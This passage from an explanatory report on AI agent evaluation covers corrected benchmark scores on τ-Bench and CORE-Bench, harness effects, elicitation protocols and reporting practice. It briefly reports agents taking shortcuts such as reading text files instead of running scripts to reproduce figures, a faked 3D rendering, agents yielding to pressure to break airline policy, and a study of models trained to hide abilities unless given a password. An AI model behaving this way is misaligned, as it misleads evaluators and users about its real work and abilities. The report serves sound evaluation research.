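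The paper's abstract says that the benchmark understated pass^5 "by nearly 50%". The difference is 19.2 points, which is 48% of the corrected score:

(40.0 − 20.8) / 40.0 = 0.48

The corrected score of 40.0% is 92% higher than the original score. Someone who read "nearly 50%" as percentage points would expect a corrected score of about 70%, and someone who read it as a relative increase would expect about 31%. The 40.0% is an average over the 25 remaining tasks, so we can't infer from it how the agents would do on the other 25 if someone repaired them.

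The same logs also contained evidence of a weakness that didn't show up in pass^5. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Correcting the score upward would have made both agents look more capable, but an airline relying on it still wouldn't have known about this weakness.

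One objection to log analysis is that a language model judging thousands of logs is another imperfect grader. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished record is much easier than doing the task. That is true of a refusal or a missing tool, which anyone can recognise, but less true of a subtle error in work the judge couldn't have done itself, like the faked 3D rendering in the previous section. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write its instructions.

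Counting how often a behaviour occurs in passing runs and in failing runs is useful. If agents take a shortcut only in runs that fail anyway, the shortcut isn't inflating the score.

### Change one setting at a time

CORE-Bench shows how to separate the effects of several faults. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the developers' standard harness, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before anyone changed the grading. After corrections to nine tasks, the score rose to 95%. Switching harnesses accounts for 36 points of the 53-point rise, and the corrections account for 17.

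The developers regraded eight tasks as correct after reading the model's answers, and removed the one with the missing dataset. Removing that task adds only about 2 points, so most of the 17-point rise, from 78% to 95%, came from regrading. Some of the eight tasks were ambiguous. In others, the range of accepted answers was too narrow, because the developers had set it from the variation between three runs of each task. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and a tiny rounding difference was enough to fail an answer. Kirgis and colleagues attribute an underestimate of 17% to these strict ranges, but that figure evidently refers to the whole rise, which is in percentage points and includes the other faults.

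The split also depends on the order of the changes. With Claude Code, the grader rejected about 18% of correct results (1 − 78/95). If it had rejected the same share with CORE-Agent, fixing the grading first would have raised the score from 42% to about 51%, and changing the harness would then have added 44 points. The grading fix would therefore add about 9 points if it came first, compared with 17 if it came second. It would add less with CORE-Agent because that agent produced fewer correct answers for the grader to reject. In either order, the harness change adds more points than the grading fix.

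To measure this properly, an evaluator would test all four combinations of old and new harness with old and new grading. The fourth combination would need no new runs, because the evaluator could regrade saved answers.

The other models gained much less from the new harness, and one lost points:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
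| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | almost −10 |

Opus 4.1 had the best score of the four with CORE-Agent and the worst with Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 95% with two failed tasks, which implies about 40 tasks in the benchmark and a standard error of around 7 points for each score. The smaller changes could be partly noise, but the 36-point gain is too large for that.

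The developers don't know what caused the difference. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Both 4.5 models in the table gained more than the older ones, which fits the first explanation, but Sonnet 4 gained nearly as much as Sonnet 4.5. The table can't settle the question because switching harnesses changes the prompts, the tools and the way the agent works all at once. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would test the second explanation.

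The 95% also has the bias described above, because the developers corrected answers the grader had failed but reported no similar check of those it had passed. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that reproduced figures by reading text files instead of running the scripts, which could earn a pass on this kind of task. Checking the failures was still worthwhile, because the best agents scored only about 20% when the developers built CORE-Bench, and many of the grading faults became visible only once an agent could solve the affected tasks, sometimes by a correct method the developers hadn't expected.

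### Keep the questions for tuning and testing apart

Trying other prompts, tools and harnesses can uncover hidden ability, but it can also inflate a score if the evaluator keeps whichever version did best on the test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, treats each elicitation attempt as an experiment. The researcher sets a baseline, decides how to analyse the results, runs a small pilot and keeps test material out of the tuning. The protocol also calls for fixing obvious failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that might help.

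Researchers at AISI record both failed and successful attempts. This saves colleagues from repeating the failures and lets readers judge how much of the best result is due to luck. AISI notes that good elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so evaluators who skip it could miss an ability altogether.

The network recommends dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap. The evaluator explores by hand with two to five questions, tunes the prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the rest, and uses the remaining 20% to 30% once, for the final score. The network calls tuning on the test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

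These proportions don't suit small benchmarks. A quarter of CORE-Bench would be about 10 tasks, and a score of 50% on 10 tasks has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The network calls the proportions a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. With so few tasks, it would be better to tune on a different set of similar tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the test.

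A model may have an ability even if better prompts don't raise its score. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, 2025) tested methods for drawing out abilities on models trained to hide an ability they were known to have. Some of these models showed the ability only when the prompt contained a password. Prompting recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, while a method that alters the model's internal activity did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered the ability.

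The study recommends further training wherever possible. But training can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. One control is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill rather than revealed it.

### Report the full configuration

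Readers often can't repeat any of these checks because the published report leaves out too much. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the software environment. The averages are rough because one person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, but the finding about cost is more reliable because it is easy to see whether a paper reports one.

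A useful report gives the exact model version, the company serving it, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the token and time limits, and the versions of the harness and grader. The serving company matters because some providers replace a model without changing its name, and some resellers offer compressed versions by default, as Kapoor and colleagues found. The network suggests a small first run to check that the results roughly match the developer's published scores. A large difference may mean that the evaluator is testing a degraded copy.

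Evaluators can also report the result of the flattening test and several metrics, such as partial credit next to the strict score and pass@k next to pass^k. If the harness affects the score, they can follow ARC Prize and report results from a standard harness and the provider's own under separate labels.

Official guidance is moving in this direction. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. NIST has also published statistical models that separate the difficulty of questions from the ability of AI models, and found that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

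Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft focuses too much on accuracy. An agent that fails the same 30% of tasks every time is easier to use safely than one that fails a different 30% on each run, because users can learn which tasks to avoid. The researchers therefore recommend repeating every task, as they did five times in their own study of 14 models, and rewording the instructions to see whether the result changes.

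They also found that a faulty grader affects more than the accuracy score. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. When they removed the known faulty tasks from τ-Bench, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures than it had on the full benchmark.

Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, points out that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise. But published questions can end up in training data, so the network suggests keeping some of them private. Kirgis and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that developers remove sensitive details from the logs and give independent evaluators controlled access to the edited logs.

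### Compare the score with an independent measure

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and an accurate grader may measure something narrower than people assume. The best check is to measure the same ability in another way, ideally one that doesn't share the benchmark's weaknesses. A second benchmark with the same harness and kind of tests could agree with the first because both contain the same error. METR's review was more informative because it replaced the automatic tests with the judgement of software maintainers, who decide what code to accept.

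If the two measures disagree, finding out which is wrong takes more work. For example, the maintainers' lower acceptance rates partly reflected style. An evaluator can narrow down the cause by having people mark functional errors and style problems separately.

CORE-Bench has been checked this way too. Its tasks cover only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes, and each requires only a few specific results, not the whole paper, so a score of 95% doesn't mean an agent can reproduce 95% of published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up study, corrected the benchmark again and added a set of tasks from outside its original range. It also included a small randomised experiment on real reproduction work, in which people working with an agent finished about twice as fast.
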